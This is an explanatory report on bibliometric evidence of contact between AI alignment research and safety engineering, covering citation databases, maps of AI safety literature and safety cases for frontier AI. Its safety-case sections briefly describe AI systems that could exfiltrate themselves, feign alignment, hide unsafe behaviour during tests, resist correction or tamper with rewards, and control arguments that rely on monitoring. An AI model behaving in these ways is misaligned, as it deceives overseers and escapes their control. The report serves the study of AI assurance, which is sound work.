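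Matching papers by title avoids much of this. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) took the titles of 60,406 papers from the official proceedings of seven AI and language-processing conferences, including NeurIPS and ICLR, and found 99.3% of them in Semantic Scholar. This coverage makes Semantic Scholar the best starting point for alignment research published at conferences, though the papers' reference lists may still have gaps.

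### SafeComp, ISSC and the engineering journals

SafeComp is easy to find in dblp, which lists the 2025 meeting as volume 15954 of Springer's series *Lecture Notes in Computer Science*. dblp also lists the separate workshop volume, *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2025 Workshops. Proceedings* (2026), which has a Springer DOI. The workshop volume is worth including because it contains WAISE, a workshop on AI safety engineering, where contact with alignment research seems more likely than at the main conference. Li and colleagues excluded workshops from their AI sample, but doing the same for SafeComp would make the fields look further apart.

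Inconsistent dates and venue names can still cause errors. The 2025 meeting took place in September, but dblp dates the proceedings to 2026, so a study that selects papers by year may put them in the wrong one. OpenAlex collects papers first and attaches venues afterwards, and in one two-week clean-up it merged 27,728 duplicate records of journals and other sources. When CSET's sources disagree about a venue, the corpus keeps the name that comes last alphabetically. A paper listed under both "Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security" and "Lecture Notes in Computer Science" would therefore be listed under the series name, and a search for the conference would miss it.

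It is unclear whether dblp, Scopus or any of the other databases index the proceedings of the International System Safety Conference (ISSC). Researchers could check by searching each database for a dozen known ISSC papers before starting a study. If the proceedings are missing, the engineering sample will lean towards academics and omit many practitioners. Practitioners probably cite alignment research less than academics do, so omitting them would make the fields look closer than they are.

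Elsevier and IEEE deposited no abstracts with Crossref in 2023 or 2024, according to research that Borrego and Urbano cite. A vocabulary study that relied on Crossref would therefore have almost no recent text from the two Elsevier journals and the two IEEE conferences, DSN and ISSRE, which are four of the main engineering outlets. Roytburg and Miller had a similar problem with dblp in their study of AI safety and ethics, and filled in abstracts from Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and OpenReview. OpenReview, which hosts reviews for several AI conferences, would be little help with the engineering journals.

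Web of Science and Scopus cover journals better than conferences. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) reports gaps in Web of Science's coverage of important conferences, although that finding is now old. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched both databases for *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of AI safety research. They had to add 117 candidate papers by following references from 11 influential works, and they warn that the review still misses forum posts and much of arXiv.

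### Standards, theses and industrial reports

Engineers often cite documents other than papers, such as standards, accident reports and manufacturers' manuals. If Web of Science or Scopus does not index a cited document, it still keeps the reference as a secondary entry and counts it towards the length of the reference list, whereas OpenAlex drops the reference. Borrego and Urbano describe an article with nine references, of which OpenAlex had five. Three of the four missing references were to US Department of Education publications, and the fourth was to a book that OpenAlex indexed but had failed to link.

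*Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024) compared the references recorded for 16.8 million recent publications that all three databases index. OpenAlex had 586 million references, while the other two had about 726 million each. OpenAlex linked references to works in its own database about as well as the others did, so much of the shortfall is probably references to documents it doesn't index.

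When a database omits references to standards, safety engineering papers can look closer to alignment research than they are. If an engineering paper has 30 references, including ten to standards and one to an alignment paper, 3.3% of its references are to alignment research. Without the standards, that share rises to 5%. But if an alignment paper cites ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, omitting that link to safety engineering makes the fields look further apart. Scopus or Web of Science would be better for this part of a study, although somebody would still have to match entries by hand, since authors may cite the same standard by its number, its title or a national edition.

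Theses are somewhat easier to find. OpenAlex offers an optional set of 192 million additional records from university repositories and DataCite, another DOI registry, though their metadata is poorer. A study that uses only the standard version may miss many theses. Google Scholar covers theses and reports widely, but it has no bulk download and less control over the quality of its sources. None of these databases include confidential industrial work, and ETO says it cannot know how much exists.

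### Forum posts

Citation databases barely cover posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, because the posts have no DOIs and mostly use hyperlinks instead of formal references. Many of their authors also write under pseudonyms. When a paper cites a post in its bibliography, OpenAlex usually loses the reference, as it does with references to standards.

Extracting the links would take a few months of careful work but no unusual techniques. LessWrong has a public programming interface for downloading posts in bulk, and a 2022 dataset of alignment research already contains many of them. Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, so a researcher would have to merge the two copies, then extract every link and identify the document it leads to. One paper may have an arXiv page, a PDF, a conference page and a laboratory's announcement, and older links may be dead.

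Someone also has to decide what counts as a citation. A link to an accident investigation surely counts if it supports an argument. A link to an encyclopedia entry on nuclear reactors probably doesn't, and a link to a bookseller's page for a system safety textbook could be counted or not. Some posts name a book without linking to it, so software would also have to search the text for titles. Having two people code the same sample would show how reliable the procedure is.

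Even formal reference lists are hard to convert into data. Koloveas and colleagues used software to extract 1.05 million references from about 60,000 computer science papers, but could match only 49% of the references to dblp. Some of the rest were presumably to works outside computer science, as part of the safety engineering literature is. Links in posts would probably be easier to identify than formal references when they lead to arXiv, and harder when they lead elsewhere.

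Including forum posts would reveal more contact between the fields, but it might not raise the share of citations that goes to engineering. Posts tend to link to other posts, and adding thousands of these links could lower that share. A study should therefore report forum links separately. Pseudonyms more clearly lead to an undercount of people who work in both fields, because an engineer who posts under a made-up name will not be counted as one of them.

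### Duplicates, names and delays

A database may treat the preprint and the conference version of an alignment paper as two works and split the citations between them. Borrego and Urbano found an extreme case in biology, where OpenAlex had one record of a *Nature* article with 3,729 citations and a second, attributed to the index PubMed, with 66,550. If a study collects only the conference versions, engineers who cited only the preprints will appear not to have cited alignment research.

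Duplicates also inflate the size of a field. In the invented example used earlier, engineers made 300 references to alignment, when they would have made 600 by choosing blindly. If duplicates raised alignment's share of the pool from 10% to 12%, the expected number would rise to 720, and the ratio of actual to expected references would fall from 0.5 to 0.42. Both effects make the fields look further apart. But duplicates can also make the fields look closer by raising a raw count of contacts, because an alignment paper that cites an engineer and appears twice counts as two contacts.

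CSET treats two records as the same work if they match on any two of title, abstract, reference list and DOI. One match is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also agree. CSET also merges records from the same year with near-identical titles and abstracts. A preprint that reaches a conference a year later with a new title, a rewritten abstract and a few more references would still be counted as a separate work. Roytburg and Miller avoided this problem by leaving out arXiv, but they also lost every paper that never reached one of the conferences they covered. Engineering has duplicates too, when researchers expand a conference paper into a journal article.

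Errors in author names can make the overlap between the two fields look larger or smaller than it is. If a database splits one person into several profiles, it can hide a researcher who publishes in both fields. Schenkel's (2018) slides about dblp show six profiles with the same ORCID, all for variants of the name Xun Xu. After importing 625,000 ORCIDs, dblp had found 4,500 suspected duplicates of this kind. OpenAlex had three profiles for the Nobel laureate Claudia Goldin.

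The reverse error, where two people with the same name share a profile, makes the fields look closer than they are and may distort the results more. If 20 people really published in both fields, 20 false merges among several thousand authors would double the apparent number. The list of authors who appear to have published in both fields should be short enough to check by hand.

Databases also take time to index new papers. ETO warns that the latest two years in its corpus may be materially incomplete. Roytburg and Miller left out NeurIPS and ICML 2025 because the proceedings were not yet available. Web searches can also miss recent papers. PMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* say that Google often indexes only part of a large volume in the first months. If contact between the fields is growing, as the number of AI papers at SafeComp suggests, these delays make the fields look further apart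 than they now are.

The most workable design is probably to list papers from dblp and the official proceedings, take their references from Semantic Scholar, and use Scopus for the journals and standards. Checking perhaps 200 reference lists from each field by hand would then give an estimate of what is still missing.

| Source | Alignment side | Safety engineering side | Likely direction of error |
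|---|---|---|---|
| dblp | Lists NeurIPS and ICML; no forums | Lists SafeComp and its workshops; ISSC unknown | Further apart, through split author profiles |
| Crossref | Misses many conference papers | Good for Springer, Elsevier and IEEE papers, but few recent abstracts from the last two | Engineers citing alignment: further apart. The reverse: closer |
| OpenAlex | Includes arXiv, with duplicates | Loses references to most standards and reports | Duplicates: further apart. Lost standards: mostly closer |
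| Semantic Scholar | Has nearly all NeurIPS and ICLR papers | Less certain for standards and reports | Unclear, probably small |
| Scopus, Web of Science | Miss forums and much of arXiv | Strong on journals; keep references to standards | Further apart |
| Dimensions | Probably weak where DOIs are missing | Probably good for journals | Probably like Crossref |
| CSET corpus | Conferences and arXiv; last two years thin | Inherits the gaps in OpenAlex | Further apart for recent work |
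| Forum links | The only direct record of posts | Few engineers post there | Leaving them out hides contact but may raise the rate |

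## What do existing maps of AI safety research show about safety engineering?

Researchers have mapped AI safety research several times since 2020 by sorting papers into topics, mostly to find out what the field works on and how fast it is growing. None of these maps measures how often AI safety and safety engineering cite each other, though some compare AI safety with a different field, as Roytburg and Miller did with AI ethics. Safety engineering is usually a small part of these maps or absent from them. But in most cases the rules for choosing papers and topics made that result likely, so the maps are weaker evidence of separation than they look.

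### The latest figures

The newest map covers the three conferences where alignment researchers mostly publish. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a LessWrong post with public code and data, uses a language model to classify 55,794 papers from their titles and abstracts. These are all the papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. The model classified 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety papers. The yearly share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

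The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics. The largest is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, with 657 papers. Alignment training has 457, and adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail, has 298. None of the 17 topics is safety engineering, hazard analysis or safety cases.

However, the 17 topics add up to exactly 2,328 papers, with no category for leftovers, so any paper presenting a safety case would have had to go under another topic. There are probably few such papers, since the topics that would suit them best, "control" and "policy and governance", have only 35 papers between them. But the lack of a safety case category mainly reflects how the post divides up the field.

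They also put "truthfulness, reliability & XAI" (explainable AI) in a separate class, outside AI safety, although reliability is part of dependability. A paper on how often a pedestrian detector fails would probably go in this class and not be counted as safety research, even though the two fields are most likely to overlap in papers of this kind.

Much of the growth comes from people outside the established AI safety organisations. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers with retrievable full text had a verified link to an organisation or funder on the study's list. Some of the newcomers may be engineers, but the data don't record what they worked on before. The study suggests analysing citation networks as future work.

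CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts far more papers because it searches all of AI and uses a broad definition. ETO's topic page *AI safety* lists 11,829 English-language articles with an American author for 2019–2024, or 21% of its total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall. If the error rates from ETO's test of its classifier apply throughout, the true number would be about 51,000.

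Earlier totals were about 30,000 for 2017–2022, in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (2024), and about 45,000 for 2018–2023, in ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025). Both analyses put AI safety at roughly 2% of AI research. The 2024 analysis also identified some prominent, fast-growing citation clusters on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection. None of the five is a safety engineering topic as such, though out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike the training data, is important for assuring self-driving cars.

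A safety engineer could accept most of ETO's definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety* describes research on making AI systems perform their intended functions, with minimal adverse side effects, in real-world conditions, and explicitly includes testing and verifying them in the settings where people use them. A SafeComp paper on assuring a pedestrian detector would therefore probably count, but one on conventional brakes would not, because ETO ran its classifier only on AI articles. The definition normally leaves out research agendas, so it probably excludes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the most cited papers in alignment.

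So ETO's total almost certainly includes some safety engineering, but ETO doesn't report how much. Robert Bosch, a major maker of anti-lock brakes, ranks eighth among companies by number of articles, with 93, ahead of Nvidia and Baidu. Some of these may be assurance papers of the kind that appear at SafeComp, but Bosch also employs machine-learning researchers who could have written the articles.

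ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026) introduced a separate topic for autonomy, which includes self-driving technology. The topic has roughly 23,000 articles for 2019–2024, and Bosch, BMW and Honda are among the companies that publish the most in it. The announcement doesn't give the number of articles that fall under both autonomy and AI safety. Counting the SafeComp papers labeled as AI safety in CSET's free file of subject predictions would be a more direct check.

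### Earlier maps built from searches

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), a CSET study, is the best known of the older maps. Toner and Acharya looked for research on robustness, reward learning and interpretability among the citation clusters in the Map of Science. Robustness research tries to keep AI systems working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. In reward learning, a system works out its goal from people instead of having programmers specify it. The search terms for robustness included some of the engineers' own vocabulary, such as "safety margin", "graceful degradation" and three spellings of "failsafe".

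They kept the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a search term and at least half were AI papers. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each, they narrowed these to 13. They then read a random sample of abstracts from each of the 13 and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% looked relevant, leaving eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

| Area | Main content of the cluster | Papers | Relevant (estimate) |
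|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning, backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine-learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models easier to interpret | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots learning from people, mostly by demonstration | 2,252 | 68% |
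| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour and feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

The last two rows have two estimates because the main text and the appendix give different ones.

Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, dominate the robustness clusters. For example, tiny changes to a photograph of a school bus can make a classifier label it an ostrich. Only the testing and verification cluster is close to safety engineering, and its 781 papers make up 13% of the robustness papers and 5% of all papers.

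Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related problems. That may be true, but the rule that half of a cluster's papers must be about AI better explains why the engineering search terms found so little engineering research. The rule excludes engineering clusters that aren't mainly about AI. A cluster on fail-safe design for railways could use the terms constantly and still be left out. So could a cluster on car safety in which 30% of the papers were about machine learning, although it would be a good place to look for contact between the fields.

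The same rule excluded the cluster containing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but Toner and Acharya described that cluster in an appendix. The cluster had 1,268 papers on the future of AI, about 41% of them relevant to AI safety. Its most cited works were Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, *Concrete Problems*, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*.

*Concrete Problems* had citation links mostly with literature about superintelligence and the singularity, rather than with work on testing learning systems, even though it is a technical paper about how such systems go wrong. This is some, though not strong, evidence that alignment and the testing of machine-learning systems had developed separately up to about 2021. Toner and Acharya don't report how many links ran between the two clusters, and CSET has rebuilt its clusters since then.

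An earlier map left out verifiability, the subject on which engineers were most likely to appear. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work published from 1985 to 2019. They adjusted the query for each subfield until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. They dropped verifiability because they could not get clean results for it. The likely reason is that "verification" is a common term in engineering, so a search for it returns many papers that have nothing to do with AI safety.

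The journals with the most technical AI safety papers in the results were *Expert Systems with Applications*, *IEEE Access*, *Neurocomputing*, *Information Sciences* and *Applied Soft Computing*. None of these specialises in safety. But the ranking covered only journals, which excluded the 48% of documents that were conference papers. SafeComp is a conference, so it could not have appeared in the ranking.

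The papers that Juric and colleagues collected are also a poor guide to alignment research. Decision trees and fuzzy systems were among the most common keywords, with 1,017 and 929 papers, presumably because the interpretability query picked up a lot of ordinary machine learning. Searches for value alignment, reward hacking and systems that accept interruption returned far fewer papers. Comparing this collection with safety engineering would therefore mostly measure how far safety engineering is from general machine learning, rather than from alignment.

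### A corpus chosen by hand

The map that covers alignment most directly was also the least likely to include safety engineering. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected a wide range of material for *Understanding AI alignment research* and based their map on 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers. They used a language model to convert each document's title and abstract into 768 numbers, using the opening paragraphs of forum posts in place of abstracts. An algorithm then divided the documents into five groups of similar texts.

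They named the groups after looking at the most prolific authors in each, then checked the names against each group's most common words:

- agent alignment, on systems that act in an environment
- alignment foundations, on basic concepts and theory
- tool alignment, on systems such as language models that turn an input into an output
- AI governance
- value alignment, on working out what people want

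Safety engineering is not among them, and the way the team built the corpus made its absence almost inevitable. For the arXiv papers, they started with an existing bibliography of alignment research. They added papers from two other bibliographies, from an alignment newsletter and from their own reading, then removed anything that wasn't about alignment. A safety engineering paper could get in only if somebody already considered it alignment research. They took the posts from the Alignment Forum, which restricts who can post.

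The researchers also chose to have five groups, and the algorithm has to put every document in one of them. If 30 of the 2,845 documents were about hazard analysis or safety cases, they would make up about 1% of the corpus, and the algorithm would almost certainly have merged them into a larger group, probably governance or agent alignment. Kirchner and colleagues describe their clustering as unbiased, which is fair in that they didn't choose the topics in advance, but an algorithm can't identify a subject that the corpus hardly contains.

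To look beyond their original list, they trained a classifier to tell their alignment papers from 1,679 other arXiv papers that the alignment papers cite. Running it on arXiv's AI section added 4,621 papers. But the classifier was trained on existing alignment papers, so it tended to find similar ones. The search also missed papers posted only in arXiv's sections for software engineering or for systems and control, where safety engineers are more likely to post.

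Those 1,679 cited papers may be more useful than the map itself. Each is cited by at least one alignment paper, so sorting them by subject would roughly show how much engineering literature alignment researchers were citing in 2022. This count would be too low, because the list covers only works on arXiv, and much of the safety engineering literature was never posted there.

### Is AI safety an extension of safety engineering?

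In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that AI safety research is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology. A reader might draw a very different conclusion from the other maps.

On 1 November 2023, they searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined an AI term, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage in a system's life. This gave 2,666 papers, and they added 117 they had found by following references. They excluded papers that weren't mainly about AI, had no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

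They then used software to link terms that occurred together in titles and abstracts. The terms formed four clusters, and the researchers matched each one to an older discipline:

| Cluster of terms | Older field with similar concerns |
|---|---|
| People and society, including trust, accountability and safety assurance | Aviation and medical safety |
| Safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error within limits | Control theory and systems engineering |
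| Supervised learning that copes with noisy data | Reliability engineering |
| Adversarial attacks and defences | Cybersecurity |

These comparisons of the fields' goals are reasonable, but similar topics are not evidence that researchers have read or cited each other. Two groups that want to keep their systems from failing will both end up studying noise, attacks and monitoring, even without contact. The match between supervised learning and reliability engineering is especially loose, because weather forecasters also want accurate predictions from noisy data, and their work is not an extension of reliability engineering.

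Supporting the claim would require checking the papers' reference lists, which the map of terms doesn't use. The match between safe reinforcement learning and control theory has the best outside support, because at least three of the papers in the review appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, which suggests contact with control engineers. Control engineering overlaps with safety engineering but is a separate discipline. For the anti-lock brakes, control engineers would design the rule that releases the pressure, and safety engineers would ask what happens if the speed estimate is wrong.

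The review includes some safety engineering. The researchers followed references from 11 influential works, one of which is a paper by Willers and colleagues on deep learning in safety-critical perception, from the 2020 SafeComp workshops. They also discuss a reusable safety argument for interpretable machine learning by Ward and Habli, a proposal by Diemert and colleagues for AI safety integrity levels, and a 2022 article by Johnson in *Safety Science*. They don't report how many of the 383 papers come from engineers. The rule against narrow applications probably lowered the number, since engineers often write about one particular system. For example, the rule would have excluded a hazard analysis of a single infusion pump.

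Alignment is a fairly small part of the review. Of the eight types of risk the researchers identified, the most common was noise and outliers, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, which covers systems that resist correction or tamper with their own reward signal. The SafeComp papers in this collection therefore show that engineers contribute to AI safety in a broad sense, but they are much weaker evidence of contact between engineers and alignment researchers.

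Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also call for work that "reintegrates" traditional safety engineering with current AI problems. Their call makes more sense if the two fields have similar aims but limited contact.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) asks whether alignment researchers follow the practices of safety-critical fields. Navaie argues that alignment resembles aviation safety because researchers in both fields have to show that something bad won't happen. Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five markers of good evidence, drawn partly from safety engineering and partly from research about reproducibility.

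Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations in some depth, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers, the 95% confidence interval for the share citing any of these runs from 0 to about 28%. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, although a larger study with two coders is in progress.

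The pilot has no comparison group, which is a bigger problem for this report. Many SafeComp papers might fail the same test, because independent checking in engineering is often the job of assessors who review a company's safety case, not of researchers who publish papers. An alignment researcher could also know the engineering literature well and still publish without an outside check.

### Maps made by engineers

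If the two fields were in close contact, alignment should appear in studies of the engineering literature. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (Odu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 92 peer-reviewed studies from January 2003 to October 2023. An assurance case is like a safety case but can also cover security or other properties. A pattern is a template for an assurance case, with blanks for the details of a particular system. SafeComp published more of the 92 studies than any other venue.

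This literature covers AI. The nine most common venues include SafeAI, a workshop on AI safety at a general AI conference. The 45 keywords that occurred at least twice fell into ten clusters, one of which contained "machine learning", "artificial intelligence", "assurance", "safety" and "ethics". Two of the 16 most cited studies are about machine learning, one in medical diagnosis and one in automated driving. The keywords that Odu and colleagues discuss do not include "alignment".

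This fits the SafeComp programmes, where the AI papers are mostly about assuring a learned component in a larger system. But the selection rules also made the study less likely to include alignment papers. It excluded preprints and technical reports, where alignment researchers would probably have published on this subject. It also ended too early to include Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) and Hilton and colleagues (2025), whom Navaie cites for adapting safety cases to AI. The set had only 92 studies, on a specialised subject, so even a handful of alignment papers would have been a lot.

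Sivakumar (2024) reviewed the literature on safety cases more generally, looking for trends and gaps. The review is part of *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, a master's thesis from York University in Toronto, where Odu's team also works. Its main findings were that some important areas had no complete safety cases and that engineers needed ways to build them automatically. The thesis focuses on machine learning, but specifically on its use in self-driving cars.

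*Forty years of Safety Science* (2019), by Merigó, Miranda and colleagues, used Web of Science to map citations, co-authorships and keywords in the journal *Safety Science* from 1976 to 2016. The map is almost useless for this question because it ends before alignment research grew. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out in June 2016, and Kirchner and colleagues found fewer than 20 alignment documents a year on arXiv and the Alignment Forum before rapid growth began in 2017. Authors in *Safety Science* had very little alignment research to cite, so its absence from the map would not show that they neglected it.

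Johnson's 2022 article shows that the journal has since published at least one paper that AI researchers count as AI safety. Merigó and colleagues also mapped co-citations and bibliographic coupling. Repeating their analysis for the years since 2016 would take fairly little work and would show whether the journal's papers have begun to cite alignment research.

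## How often do the two literatures cite each other?

No published study seems to have measured how often alignment research and safety engineering cite each other. The closest studies compare AI safety with AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied how papers in those two fields refer to each other, and Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers together. Their figures can't be used to estimate citations between alignment and safety engineering, because safety engineers and AI ethicists have quite different reasons to read an alignment paper. The remaining evidence is the reference lists of individual papers and a small group of alignment papers, mostly from 2024 and 2025, that borrow the safety case from engineering.

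### Counts from three reference lists

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that handing alignment research to AI agents could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments. On the engineering side, *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) proposes analysing AI systems with concepts from control engineering, such as stability and robustness. Many of its examples come from automated driving.

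In the table below, a reference in an alignment paper counts as safety engineering if the cited work is a paper from a safety engineering conference or journal, a safety standard, or a textbook or report on assuring safety-critical systems. A reference in the engineering paper counts as alignment if the cited work is mainly about making AI systems do what people intend. The last column adds works that might count under looser criteria.

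| Paper | References | To the other field | With borderline works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues (alignment, 2016) | 170 | 0 | 3 (1.8%) |
| Bowkis and colleagues (alignment, 2026) | 35 | 1 (2.9%) | 2 (5.7%) |
| Ullrich and colleagues (engineering, 2025) | 272 | 1 (0.4%) | 3 (1.1%) |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that systems with harmful results their designers didn't intend turn up in almost any engineering discipline. It cites a blog post for this, by Jacob Steinhardt, one of the paper's six authors. The three borderline works, two on aircraft and one on motorway traffic, are about formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. The paper calls the aircraft work impressive but says that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning. That is a fair reason not to rely on formal verification, but it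 doesn't apply to hazard analysis, which engineers also use on systems they can't verify. The reference list also includes at least four works on control engineering, so the authors had read some engineering, though little of it was about safety.

The one engineering work that Bowkis and colleagues cite is *Assurance 2.0*, a manifesto on safety cases by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. They cite it when discussing a problem with combining evidence. Ten research papers may each suggest that an AI system isn't secretly pursuing its own goals, but if all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, together they are hardly stronger than one. *Assurance 2.0* proposes Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain claims depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest that such techniques may help, though they don't apply them. They cite the manifesto's arXiv version, so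 a count based on venues would have missed the citation. The borderline work, from a medical informatics journal, is a review of automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust automated advice too much.

Ullrich and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems* for the point that analysing AI systems and assuring their safety is critical. They cite the two borderline works, an international report on AI safety and a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, for definitions of AI safety. A definition as broad as ETO's would give a higher count, because the reference list also includes papers on safe reinforcement learning and on detecting unfamiliar inputs. The paper is also not very typical of safety engineering, since only five of its 272 references are to work published in SafeComp, ISSRE or *Reliability Engineering and System Safety*.

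These numbers don't give a rate for either field, because they come from only three papers, which weren't chosen at random. References to engineering are also likely to be concentrated in a few alignment papers. Suppose that one alignment paper in 20 is about safety cases and gives 20 of its 50 references to engineering, while the other 19 papers give none. The true rate would be 2%. A random sample of ten papers would contain no safety-case paper about 60% of the time and give a rate of zero. If it contained one, it would give a rate of 4%. A random sample of 200 papers would give a useful estimate, usually between 1% and 3%.

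Choosing papers by hand can produce almost any citation figure. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the way alignment researchers use safety cases. By a rough count, half of its 85 references are to work on alignment and the safety of the most capable AI systems, and 40% are to safety engineering. Adding this paper to the table would make engineers look very familiar with alignment research, but only because that research is the paper's subject.

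### Safety cases in alignment research

Alignment papers about safety cases cite much more engineering work than the two papers in the table. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first. Researchers and a proposed California law had called for AI developers to provide evidence that their systems were safe, without explaining what the evidence should look like. The paper tries to fill in those details. It introduces the safety case as a method that six UK industries use, citing a 2016 paper by Sujan and colleagues.

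They modelled their procedure on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers go through the parts of a system and work out how each could fail and what would happen. For an AI system, developers first describe the planned deployment and list the outcomes they have to rule out, such as a copy of the model leaving the company's server. They then justify their assumptions about the setting, for example that customers will follow the terms of service. Next they divide the system into smaller parts, estimate the risk from each part alone, and consider how the parts might cause harm together. They write up the result in goal structuring notation, a kind of flow chart that connects claims with the reasoning and evidence behind them. The authors also took from civil aviation the principle that the worse an outcome is, the less likely it has to be.

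The arguments that fill this structure are mostly new. Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds:

- inability: the AI system couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions
- control: the system couldn't cause one because of safeguards such as monitoring
- trustworthiness: the system could cause one but reliably behaves as people intend
- deference: AI advisers that are at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system to be safe

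They expect developers to rely on the inability argument while systems are fairly weak and to move down the list as systems become more capable. Safety engineering had no existing version of the trustworthiness argument to borrow. One way to make that argument is to show that an AI system isn't pretending to be aligned while it waits for a good opportunity to misbehave, which engineers don't have to show for a brake controller.

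*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) followed seven months later. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems. The paper takes its definition of a safety case from a 2007 UK Ministry of Defence standard, and its first two sections cite at least 15 other works on safety cases or system safety. It uses these partly to explain the method's history. Regulators in energy and transport used to require companies to follow fixed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics said the rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems comprehensively.

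They also cite several engineers, including Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher at MIT, for the criticism that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance. They cite a paper by Ibrahim Habli and colleagues to show that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, but add that practitioners mostly consider them effective.

Both teams changed the method deliberately. Buhl and colleagues concentrate on catastrophic risks because the AI companies' safety policies do. They also think frontier AI is unusually difficult to assure. An engineer normally argues that a system is safe for a given use, but anybody with an account can use a chatbot for almost anything, so Buhl and colleagues allow the "setting" to be a release to the general public. They like safety cases partly because developers can choose the evidence that suits each system, which should keep the method useful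 while the technology changes quickly. Writing the argument down also helps outsiders find its weak points. But they stress that their example is only a sketch, and that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure future systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

Another reason not to copy engineering exactly, according to Navaie, is that an advanced AI system might hide unsafe behaviour during a test, so passing is weaker evidence than it would be for an aircraft part. Navaie cites standards and official guidance from aviation, medical devices and nuclear power, including an aviation target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The paper uses this figure only as an analogy, because alignment researchers have no accident statistics from which to calculate their own.

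The two 2024 papers soon became standard references. The International AI Safety Report, a 2025 review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses both to define safety cases, according to Feakins and colleagues. So does the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from the same year. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, also began working on safety cases in 2024. Its researchers have since used Clymer and colleagues' categories to write more detailed examples, including an inability argument about cyberattacks and a control argument.

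This makes citations harder to interpret. A researcher who learns about safety cases from the International AI Safety Report may well cite Clymer and colleagues or Buhl and colleagues, whose papers a study would classify as alignment research. The idea could therefore spread through alignment research while the share of references to engineering work falls. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Buhl, may be an example. They mention safety cases several times but cite only one engineering work.

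### The criticism from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, surveyed 13 documents on safety cases for frontier AI from 2024 and 2025. Habli is the engineer Buhl's team had cited as doubting the evidence. Most of the documents came from the UK AI Security Institute, AI companies or two research organisations, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. None had gone through formal peer review. Two are company policies, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Of the other 11, nine have at least one of four people as an author: Marie Buhl, Joshua Clymer, Tomek Korbak and Geoffrey Irving. Work on safety cases is the clearest example of alignment researchers citing engineers, but it depends heavily on a few people.

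Feakins and colleagues found that all 13 documents draw on safety engineering in some way, but they criticise how the documents use it. One of their examples is a template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that an AI system can't help with cyberattacks. The template puts evidence directly under the claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. The same mistake with anti-lock brakes would be to put a test-track report under the claim that drivers will keep control on public roads, without arguing that the surface, tyres and speeds in the test were representative. The criticism is reasonable, although it partly reflects the rules of the template's notation. In the critics' own example, which uses goal structuring notation, the lowest claims also rest directly on evidence.

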